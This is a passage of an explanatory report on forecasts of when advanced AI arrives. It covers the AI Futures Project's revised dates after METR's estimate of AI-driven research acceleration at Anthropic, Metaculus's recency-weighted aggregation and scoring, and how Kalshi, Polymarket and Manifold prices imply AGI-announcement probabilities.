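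| Median for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

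The August changes were smaller, despite the new methods. The dates now explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for example. Earlier dates were inconsistent about this.

The authors set the August medians by judgment, starting from the model's results. Lifland moved the model's date later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

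The team also measured progress against *AI 2027*, a scenario that goes from full coding automation to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within 2027. It then offers two endings, a race and a slowdown. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the range was 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The speed-up AI gave to software research was among the measures furthest behind schedule.

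### November: METR's estimate and the filtered model

That measure appeared to jump ahead of schedule within three months. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, where they had access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. On 5 November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

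The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Growth on this index rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The increase is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered when it began in late 2025.

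The AI Futures Project concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also undercut an earlier revision to the project's forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the team had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

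The team then kept only the simulated futures from its existing model that matched the 1.7 estimate. The futures differ because each run of the program draws new values for the model's many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's research judgment improves.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 simulated futures matched. Those 30 barely affected the median before the filter, but the filtered forecast is based only on them. Most have several inputs that favour fast progress, so SAR follows soon, with a median of February 2027. In a typical remaining future, AI's research judgment had already reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026.

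This is a sound way to learn from evidence if the true explanation for the speed-up is among the futures that remain. If Anthropic made a one-off gain of a kind the model cannot represent, the filter keeps the wrong futures and the date is too early. The authors investigated why their model had missed the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion.

They also tried simpler methods, which do not depend on the filter:

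| Trend extended | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues weighed all of this and agreed that SAR would likely arrive in 2027. Top-Expert-Dominating AI was the milestone they forecast that is closest to AGI in the usual sense, and their estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

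### Benchmarks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch AI had tried six models on its own work and that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

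A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon had lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the horizon for real work takes longer to double, the delay grows with each further doubling.

METR's newest results partly support this worry. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part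 of AI research, so this result is directly relevant to SAR.

Forecasters who expect early dates reply that AI research involves an unusual amount of work that computers can check, such as making training code run faster. They can also point to preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgment on checkable tasks. Forecasters disagree about how much of the remaining work computers can't check.

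An earlier survey suggests that AI's performance on long research projects might settle the question. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the superforecasters supposed that AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, their median rose to 18%, close to the experts'. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on day-long benchmark tasks.

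### Compute, money and adoption

Recent progress has depended on rapid growth in spending, which cannot continue indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post attributes much of this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks. Companies could multiply spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The post forecasts that horizon growth will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

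By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the yearly tripling of compute by itself multiplied research output by about 1.6 a year, and if compute stopped growing, researchers would have to become about 2.5 times as productive every year to make up for it. At the current rate of improvement, AI could supply that gain for a year or two, but the required gains compound.

So far, revenue has helped pay for the growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. A shortage of money therefore seems more likely to affect forecasts for the 2030s than for 2027, unless investors suddenly pull back.

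Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the team's dates, because SAR needs only one AI company to use its own product. Hospitals, courts and factories may take years to use AI that could already do their work, which is why Sarma and colleagues separate the arrival of a capability from its deployment. Adoption matters much more for the question of when AI will have taken over most jobs. A forecaster could accept SAR in 2027 and still give a date decades later for that question.

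### Evidence the public cannot see

The November revision depends heavily on a report that outsiders can only partly check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. The redactions cover the evidence for one of the report's main conclusions, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

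There are still reasons to trust the report. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could say which findings depended on redacted material. It was also willing to contradict the company, judging it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but readers cannot check it, and METR's own range remains wide.

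The low end of that range would change the forecast. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, so there would be no surprise to explain with the filter. Including models from all developers in the index gives a speedup of 1.4, which puts AI's contribution at about 1.3. METR says the lower figure could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

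Doubts about AI's share matter less for the simplest extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues calculated that SAR would likely arrive by the end of 2027 if research judgment kept improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from AI. That date does not depend on METR's 80% guess, but it assumes that the recent rate is real and will last another year.

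## How Metaculus combines its members' forecasts

Metaculus uses a formula to combine its members' forecasts into the single forecast the public sees. About 1,800 people had forecast on the general AI question when Longterm Wiki saved copies of the question's page in February and March 2026, and Metaculus listed 1,900 by July.

### From one member's forecast to the published date

A member uses sliders to draw a curve over future dates. One slider sets the most likely date and the others change the curve's shape. Members can combine up to five such curves, so someone who expects AGI either by 2029 or not until the 2040s can represent both possibilities. Below the sliders, Metaculus shows the member's median and quartiles next to the community's.

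Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each member and numbers these forecasts from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest. Each one gets a weight that grows with its number:

w(*n*) ∝ e^√*n*

The next step depends on the type of question. On a yes-or-no question, each member gives a single probability, and the community prediction is the weighted median. Metaculus sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the total passes half. The probability at that point is the median.

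On a date question, Metaculus averages the members' whole curves:

combined chance by a date = sum of (weight × member's chance by that date) ÷ sum of weights

The published AGI date is the median of this averaged curve, the date at which it crosses 50%, and may differ from every member's own median. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of Metaculus forecasts during an epidemic, describes the same kind of weighted combination.

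### An example with five members

Suppose five members have forecast when AGI will arrive. Ann's forecast is the oldest and Eve's is the newest. Each forecast's weight comes from the formula, scaled so that the five weights add up to 100%.

| Member | Weight | Chance by end of 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Ben | 14% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
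| Cat | 19% | 20% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Dan | 25% | 30% | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Eve | 32% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% |

If the question were "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?", the plain median would be Cat's 20%. Ann, Ben and Cat together hold only 43% of the weight, and adding Dan's share takes the total past half, so the weighted median is Dan's 30%.

For the date question, the weighted average of the five curves gives a 44% chance by the end of 2032 and 55% by the end of 2034. If the chance rises evenly in between, the combined curve crosses 50% in February 2034. With equal weights, it would cross in November 2035. Here the more recent forecasts also have earlier dates, so recency weighting makes the combined date 21 months earlier.

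Now an AI company releases an impressive model. Cat raises her four figures to 35%, 52%, 64% and 72%, and then Eve raises hers to 65%, 77%, 84% and 88%. The others leave their forecasts unchanged. Cat's forecast is now newer than Dan's, so the two forecasts swap weights.

| | Yes-or-no question (by end of 2030) | Date question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, before the release | 20% | November 2035 |
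| Recency weights, before the release | 30% | February 2034 |
| Recency weights, after Cat and Eve update | 35% | October 2032 |
| Recency weights, if only Ann responds and repeats her old forecast | 20% | January 2036 |

Two updates move the date forward by about 15 months, although the three silent members still hold 43% of the weight. The yes-or-no figure rises by only five points. It would be 35% whether Eve said 65% or 99%, because a median depends on the order of the answers and hers is the highest either way. On the date question, each percentage point Eve adds raises the combined curve by about a third of a point.

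In the last row, Ann repeats her forecast. This makes it the newest, so its weight rises from 9% to 32%. The published date becomes almost two years later, even though nobody has changed their mind. The effect is this large only because the group is tiny.

### How many of the 1,800 matter

With 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest one has about 1.2% of the weight. That is about twenty times an equal share, but too little for one person to move the date far. Metaculus says that roughly √*N* of a question's *N* forecasters need to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. For the general AI question, that is about 42 people, and the formula gives the newest 42 forecasts 40% of the weight.

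The newest 57 forecasts carry half of the total weight, and the newest 186 carry 90%. The oldest 900 together carry less than a thousandth of 1%. So although 1,800 people have taken part, the date mostly reflects the few dozen who forecast or updated most recently.

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes the combined forecast more responsive, and there is good evidence that this helps. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested several ways of combining forecasts on 899 Metaculus questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Averaging the probabilities scored 0.138 with equal weights and 0.122 with Metaculus's recency weights, an improvement of about 12%. The benefit may differ for questions about AGI's arrival because none of them has been settled,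 while all 899 questions in the test had been.

### Scores for a question that may take decades

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule. For a date question, a member's log score is the natural logarithm of the height of their curve at the date the event happened. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule is "proper", meaning that members get the best score on average by entering what they believe. Metaculus converts the log score into a Baseline score, which compares the member with a flat curve, and a Peer score, which compares the member with everyone else on the question.

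The log score depends only on the height of the forecast's probability curve at the true date. If AGI arrives in 2033, a very narrow forecast centred on 2031 can score as badly as one centred on 2060. Metaculus considered "global" scores, which use the whole curve and give credit for a near miss, but it still bases its system on the log score.

The bigger weakness for AGI questions is the long wait for a result. Metaculus averages a member's score over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open, and if the question is settled early, the remaining time counts as zero. Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for 40 years, and one year before AGI arrives a member doubles the height of their curve at the correct date. This raises their score by ln 2, or 0.69, during that last year, but adds only 0.017 when averaged over 40 years. The same improvement halfway through a six-month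 question adds 0.35, twenty times as much, and the member sees the result within three months.

The zeros stop members from inflating their scores on a question like "Will this happen before 2030?" by giving a high probability at first, when the question can only resolve as yes, and lowering it near the deadline. Still, members who want points and have limited time do better to spend it on short questions. Points may also have little appeal to members who expect AGI to upend the economy before Metaculus awards them.

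When Metaculus introduced its current scores in November 2023, it made long-running questions count towards medals covering longer periods. This gives members some reason to forecast on these questions, but they still have to wait for them to resolve.

### Stale forecasts

Recency weighting reduces the influence of old forecasts only when new ones arrive. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, notes that the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on the time between them. If nobody submitted a forecast for six months, the weights would not change and the published forecast would be six months old.

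By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the member updates or reaffirms it, and it sends a reminder first. This removes neglected forecasts within weeks on a question lasting a few months, but a forecast on a 40-year question can stand untouched for four years, which is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

On the general AI question, lapsed forecasts probably make little difference, because the formula already gives almost no weight to most of the old ones. If half of the 1,800 forecasts lapsed, half the total weight would be on the newest 40 rather than the newest 57.

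Metaculus has tried to get members to return more often. It added a button for re-entering an unchanged forecast and let members sort questions by how long ago they last forecast on them (*Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*). Members can also ask for an alert when the community prediction moves by at least 10% on any question they have forecast (*New global notifications keep you current*). The alerts bring members back at a useful time, but they also show them which way the community prediction has moved.

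*Kairosis* (2024) proposes another way to handle stale forecasts, which is to estimate when opinion last shifted and give most weight to forecasts made since. The method, intended for geopolitical tournaments, outperformed standard ones. After a major model release, it could discount every forecast made before the launch, even if few people had updated. It might also treat a rush of excited newcomers as a real change of opinion.

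*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the community prediction had moved more. The most likely reason is that hard questions produce both more surprises and worse forecasts, and AGI is surely a hard question.

### Who takes part

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, which has about 15,000 forecasters and collects no demographic data on them, according to *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025). A pollster with too many young men in a sample can give their answers less weight, but nobody can do this for the AGI question without knowing who the forecasters are. If people who follow AI closely expect AGI sooner than others do, as 80,000 Hours suspects, the published date is too early to represent informed opinion in general, though by how much is unknown.

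The formula may strengthen this bias. Members who update often stay near the top of the order, and they are presumably the ones most interested in the subject. Among the 47 Metaculus members in the same 2025 study, the median number of forecasts was three and the mean was about ten, because a few people made most of them. Each member has only one standing forecast, so frequent updaters aren't counted twice, but on the general AI question they can keep their forecasts among the few dozen that count.

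Newcomers can also move the date without anyone changing their mind. If exactly 100 people joined between March and July and no existing member updated, the newcomers would hold 70% of the weight. Existing members do update, so the true share must be lower, but a shift of a few months in the published date could still be due as much to new arrivals as to forecasters learning something new.

Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* encourages members to explain their views so that forecasters can learn from each other. But the general AI question gained only about 20 comments between March and July, going from 650 to 670.

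*Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that Metaculus members can't "size" their bets, so a person who knows a subject well counts the same as someone guessing. The post replies that giving each person one vote and taking the median keeps people with wild opinions from distorting the result. Averaging curves gives similar protection. If Ann, in the example before the release, had decided that AGI would never arrive, the date would have moved only from February to May 2034.

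Neither rule corrects an error that most members share. In the mpox study, most forecasters submitted curves with medians below the true number. A bigger crowd also generally seems to help only a little on Metaculus. A reader of the Metaculus employee's analysis reported a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a question and its Brier score.

### Copying the community prediction

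A member who knows nothing about AI can enter a forecast close to the community's median and quartiles. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that Metaculus rewarded this. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. The paper also proved that, when forecasters are scored relative to one another, copying the average earns a better score than not forecasting.

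Copying does more harm than adding an uninformed vote. A copied forecast counts as new but contains only what other members already thought, so it reduces the weight of their independent forecasts while appearing to confirm them. According to the paper, people lazy enough to copy also rarely come back to update. If 42 people copied the general AI date the day before a major model release, the published date would move less than it should, because members who updated afterwards would have to outweigh the copies.

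Metaculus has since replaced the points system that the paper criticised, but it acknowledges in its *Scores FAQ* that copying the community prediction can still earn decent scores. The community prediction is better than most individual forecasts, so it has a positive Peer score, and a faithful copy would too. In its announcement of the new scores, Metaculus replied that it hides the community prediction when a question opens and monitors members' behaviour. Hiding it at the start does little to prevent copying on a question that opened in 2020, and members who want to copy it have no reason to use the optional setting that hides it.

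Copying seems less common than the incentives would suggest. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little sign of herding, although members did favour the existing median and multiples of five. One explanation, from the 2021 paper, is that most people forecast for fun and copying a number is dull. The AGI question might be more vulnerable to copying than most, since members get so little feedback showing when their own view is better than the crowd's.

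### The retired Metaculus Prediction

For years Metaculus also computed a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to members with a good record. Metaculus also "extremised" the result, pushing probabilities towards 0% or 100%, because averaging the forecasts of people who each know different things tends to produce an overly cautious answer. According to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), Metaculus usually hid this figure while a question was open so that members could not copy it.

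Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. On questions settled in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction (lower is better). *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a wider gap across all questions, 0.122 against 0.127.

Metaculus found that the Metaculus Prediction did clearly better on yes-or-no questions about AI (0.182 against 0.207, where lower is better) but slightly worse on AI questions about dates and quantities (0.103 against 0.096). The general AI question is a date question, so its readers probably lost little when Metaculus retired the weighted figure.

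The Metaculus employee's analysis compared the whole community with its top 5 to 30 members, ranked by their record before each question opened. The small groups never clearly beat the full community, and on questions with more than 200 forecasters they did worse than the combined forecast of everyone else. Removing the worst-ranked members made the community prediction slightly less accurate, perhaps because many of them were new. The analysis covered only yes-or-no questions, and its author suspected that the results might differ for date questions.

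Weighting members by past performance may also help less with AGI forecasts. The weights can come only from questions that have already resolved, and a member who is good at predicting next month's election or next year's benchmark scores may have no special ability to predict a technology that could be decades away.

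## How prediction markets price an AGI date

In a prediction market, unlike on Metaculus, a person's influence on the forecast depends on how much they bet. On 3 April 2026, according to Solflare, Kalshi's traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Each percentage is the price, in cents, of a contract that pays one dollar if OpenAI makes the announcement before the given year and nothing if it does not.

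### How an order book produces a price

Kalshi and Polymarket each keep an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. An invented order book for the 2030 contract could look like this:

| Standing offer | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Yes | 50¢ | 400 |
| Sell Yes | 47¢ | 300 |
| Sell Yes | 45¢ | 100 |
| Buy Yes | 43¢ | 200 |
| Buy Yes | 41¢ | 300 |

The gap between the highest bid, 43 cents, and the lowest offer, 45 cents, is the bid-ask spread. The midpoint is 44 cents, so a website would show 44%. A new trader who wants 600 contracts at once has to buy all 100 offered at 45 cents, all 300 at 47 and another 200 at 50. This costs $286, and the midpoint rises to 46.5 cents because the lowest remaining offer is now 50.

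Every Yes contract has a No contract on the other side. If one person pays 45 cents for Yes and another pays 55 cents for No, the exchange holds the dollar until the outcome is known. An offer to buy No at 55 cents is therefore the same as an offer to sell Yes at 45.

Real spreads can be much wider than two cents. In November 2026 Polymarket showed a 65.5% chance that Anthropic's stock-market value would fall between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents to buy, and No cost 37.3 cents, which is the same as selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The 65.5% was the midpoint between the buying and selling prices for Yes, and nobody could trade at it. The midpoints for all seven value bands added up to about 99%, but buying Yes in every band would have cost $1.115 for a payout of at most $1.

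Traders can also sell before the outcome is known. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists some of the last trades in Polymarket's contract on that announcement. One trader sold 1,750 Yes shares for $1.75 in total. Another sold the same number of No shares for about $1,748, giving up less than two dollars to get the money without waiting for the official result.

### Why a price can stand for a probability

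Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* explains a 14-cent price as a 14% chance, because a contract with a 14% chance of paying one dollar is worth 14 cents on average. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain six cents by buying at 14, and someone who thinks it is 8% expects to gain six cents by selling. Trading continues until nobody wants to bet more at the current price, and that price is the implied probability.

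People disagree, so the implied probability is a compromise between their views. A standard result describes it exactly for traders who choose their bets to make their money grow as fast as possible over the long run. If trader *i* has a bankroll of wᵢ and believes the chance is pᵢ, the price settles at

price = sum of (wᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ sum of wᵢ

If two traders with $1,000 each put the chance at 20% and 30%, and a third with $8,000 puts it at 60%, the price settles at 53 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 37%. Real traders don't follow the formula exactly, but a large bankroll can still outweigh many small ones.

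Traders can choose how much to bet, which critics complain that Metaculus members cannot do. A trader who has studied the question can therefore stake more than one who is guessing. A rich trader can also stake more without knowing more. The usual defence is that bad forecasters lose money to good ones and so lose influence. This has happened to some extent with AGI, since anyone who bought Yes for about 25 cents in early 2025, expecting OpenAI to announce AGI that year, and held on lost the whole stake. But traders who are wrong about 2030 may keep their money, and their influence on the price, for several more years.

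### Manifold's automated market maker

Many Manifold markets have too few traders for an order book to work well, because someone who wants to bet might find nobody to bet against. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a program that will always take a bet at a price set by a formula. Manifold's play money is called mana (Ṁ).

The program holds a stock of Yes shares and a stock of No shares. In a market that opens at 50%, the two rules are:

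- Yes stock × No stock stays the same after every bet
- probability = No stock ÷ (Yes stock + No stock).

If the program starts with 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares, the probability is 50%. When a trader bets Ṁ50 on Yes, the program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 Yes shares and 50 No shares and adds them to its stock, so it has 1,050 of each. It then gives the trader about 98 Yes shares, which leaves about 952 and brings the product of the two stocks back to one million. The probability rises to 52.4%. If the program had started with only 100 shares of each, the same bet would have raised the probability to 69%.

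Anyone can therefore move a small market cheaply. The page for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* offered new members Ṁ1,000. A newcomer who bet it all on Yes could move a market holding 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares from 50% to 80%. Other traders would then have a reason to bet on No, but the figure would come back down only if somebody noticed and cared enough about play money to place the bet.

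Manifold's play-money prices are more sensible than this might suggest. In March 2026, its *AI Singularity (props)* market gave a 12% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, close to Kalshi's 15% in early April and Polymarket's 12% in June. It gave Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI 11% each and Google DeepMind 10%. Manifold's traders can see the real-money prices and may have copied the OpenAI figure, so the similarity is only weak evidence that play money works as well as real money.

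A larger problem is choosing among Manifold's many AGI markets, and a reader who sees only "Manifold's AGI date" cannot tell which one it came from. In early 2025 one set of them put AGI at 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029, so the median was in 2028. Late that year, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds of AGI before 2036. The eight-year difference probably comes more from the wording of the questions and who was trading than from any change in opinion during the year.

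The person who runs a Manifold market can also leave before it is settled. The creator of the market on AGI before 2026, and of several related ones, deleted their account while people still held bets. A remaining user then asked traders whether those markets should resolve the same way as another one, which is based on a high-quality Turing test. Under that proposal, traders could have been paid according to a different definition of AGI from the one they had bet on.

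### From deadlines to a distribution

A series of contracts with different deadlines, often called a ladder, gives several points on the cumulative curve. Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance for the period in between. To get the chance that the announcement comes in that period if it has not come earlier, divide by the share that was still left:

chance if not earlier = (later price − earlier price) ÷ (100 − earlier price)

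For Kalshi's OpenAI contracts on 3 April, this gives:

| Period | Share of the total chance | Chance if not earlier | The same, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 2027 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 2028–29 | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 56% | – | – |

Traders thought the announcement was somewhat more likely in 2026 than in a typical later year, with a steady chance of about 13% a year after that. The ladder stops below 50%, so it has no median unless we extend it. If the 13% rate continued after 2029, the cumulative chance would pass 50% around October 2030.

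Kalshi's contracts on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI give a much earlier date. The two columns below come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*.

| Any company announces AGI before | 28 March 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 51% | – |
| July 2028 | 48% | – |
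| January 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| January 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| January 2031 | 62% | 73% |

If the risk was constant until 2029, the June prices put the median at about March 2028, about two and a half years before the date for OpenAI alone. An announcement by OpenAI would normally count under both contracts, so the any-company price should be at least as high. In the week around 1 April, the two prices for January 2030 deadlines differed by 13 points, roughly the chance traders gave to another company announcing AGI by then while OpenAI did not. Nearly any firm can trigger the broader contract if at least two of the news organisations on Kalshi's list have covered it.

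The ladder is much less reliable for single years. In March the prices implied a 2% chance of a first announcement in 2029 if there had been none before, followed by 12% in 2030. In June the same calculation gave 19% for 2029 and 7% for 2030. It is hard to think of any news that would raise the chance for 2029 that much and lower it for 2030, so small errors in the prices are a better explanation. The March figure for 2029 depends on a one-cent difference between two contracts, and an error of three cents in either price could have put it anywhere from below zero to about 9%.

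These are the latest full ladders with a clear date. They predate the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, so they may not reflect the market's current view.

### The cost of waiting

A trader who bought Yes at 44 cents on 3 April 2026 might have to wait 3.75 years, until the end of 2029, for a payout. In a savings account paying 4% a year, the 44 cents would grow to 51 cents by then. If Kalshi paid no interest, buying Yes would be better than saving only for a trader who put the chance above 51%.

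The same calculation applies to No. It costs 56 cents, which would grow to 65 cents in the account, so a buyer needs to be at least 65% sure that there will be no announcement, and so put the chance of one at 35% at most. People who put that chance between 35% and 51% have no reason to trade, so a price of 44 cents is compatible with any estimate in that range.

The upper limit is a little too high because Yes pays as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement. The April ladder implies that an announcement before 2030 would come after about a year and a half on average. With that shorter wait, buying Yes makes sense for a trader who puts its probability above about 47%. Buyers of No, however, always have to wait for the deadline or sell their position.

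Kalshi does pay interest, at a variable rate of 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them. This removes most of the cost. Let *g* be what a dollar would grow to elsewhere and *i* the interest that the exchange pays on a staked dollar over the same period. Buying Yes makes sense when

belief > price × (*g* − *i*)

and the rule for No is the same, with the chance of no announcement and the price of No. The next table applies both rules to the 44-cent contract, supposing that traders hold it to the deadline and that rates do not change.

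| Yearly return elsewhere | Interest on the position | Buy No below | Buy Yes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | 35% | 51% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 43% | 45% |
| 10% | none | 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 28% | 57% |

With Kalshi's interest and an alternative investment that returns 4%, the range shrinks to about two points, so the price is a fairly tight estimate again. But the people who expect AGI soonest may compare Kalshi with AI shares rather than a savings account. If they think those shares will return 10% a year, the contract looks attractive only when they put the chance above 57%. If they don't buy, that would tend to hold the price down.

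The rate could also change over the 3.75 years. It was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the payment, over half a point higher than now. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that offers contracts from several US prediction markets, pays 3.13% on the market value of positions in its own forecast contracts.

When a market pays no interest, the return traders give up by tying up their money mostly pushes up the prices of unlikely events. If Yes trades at 15 cents, someone betting against it has to tie up 85 cents to win 15. With nine months to run and 4% a year available elsewhere, that is worthwhile only for people who put the chance below about 12.5%. A buyer of Yes ties up only 15 cents and needs to put the chance at just 15.4%. Someone who thinks the chance is 13% will therefore consider the price too high but still not bet against it. This is a reason to subtract a point or two from low prices on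 a market that pays no interest, but to adjust them little on Kalshi, which pays interest.

### How much money is behind the prices

In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had 504 traders and $78,000 in trading, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The contract for 2025 finished with 1,000 traders and $358,000. Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026 had reached $1.82 million, more than twenty times the amount traded on the before-2027 contract.

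Even the $78,000 of trading volume overstates how much money was at stake, because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. The same $100 can add $1,000 to the total. Open interest, which counts only the contracts people currently hold, is a better measure of what they stand to win or lose. Struct also showed $9,139 of liquidity, so anyone with about $10,000 to spend could have moved the price a lot.

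With this little money available, good research doesn't pay. A trader who has worked out that the chance of an announcement is 7% when Yes trades at 12 cents could buy $3,000 of No at 88 cents and expect to gain about $170, if they can get that many contracts without moving the price. Few people would spend weeks studying OpenAI for that. Short-term questions attract more traders. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

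Kalshi has recruited professional market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, a 2024 filing with the US regulator for these contracts, aimed to narrow spreads and make prices more efficient. The firms' obligations covered only designated contracts during specified hours. Quoting a price on an AGI announcement is also risky for them, because somebody at the company making the announcement could know the date in advance and trade on it.

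Kalshi's rules for the any-company contract forbid trading by anyone with important non-public information, and by staff of the news organisations Kalshi uses to settle the outcome. If the rules work, the price leaves out what the best-informed people know. If insiders trade anyway, market makers lose money to them and will demand a wider spread to compensate. The Information described AI companies as scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

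### When an earlier deadline costs more

On 28 March, PredictMarketCap listed the chance of any company announcing AGI before April 2028 at 51%, and before July 2028 at 48%. These figures cannot both be right, since any announcement before April also comes before July.

In principle, a trader with no opinion about AI could profit from the mistake by buying Yes on the July deadline for 48 cents and No on the April deadline for 49.

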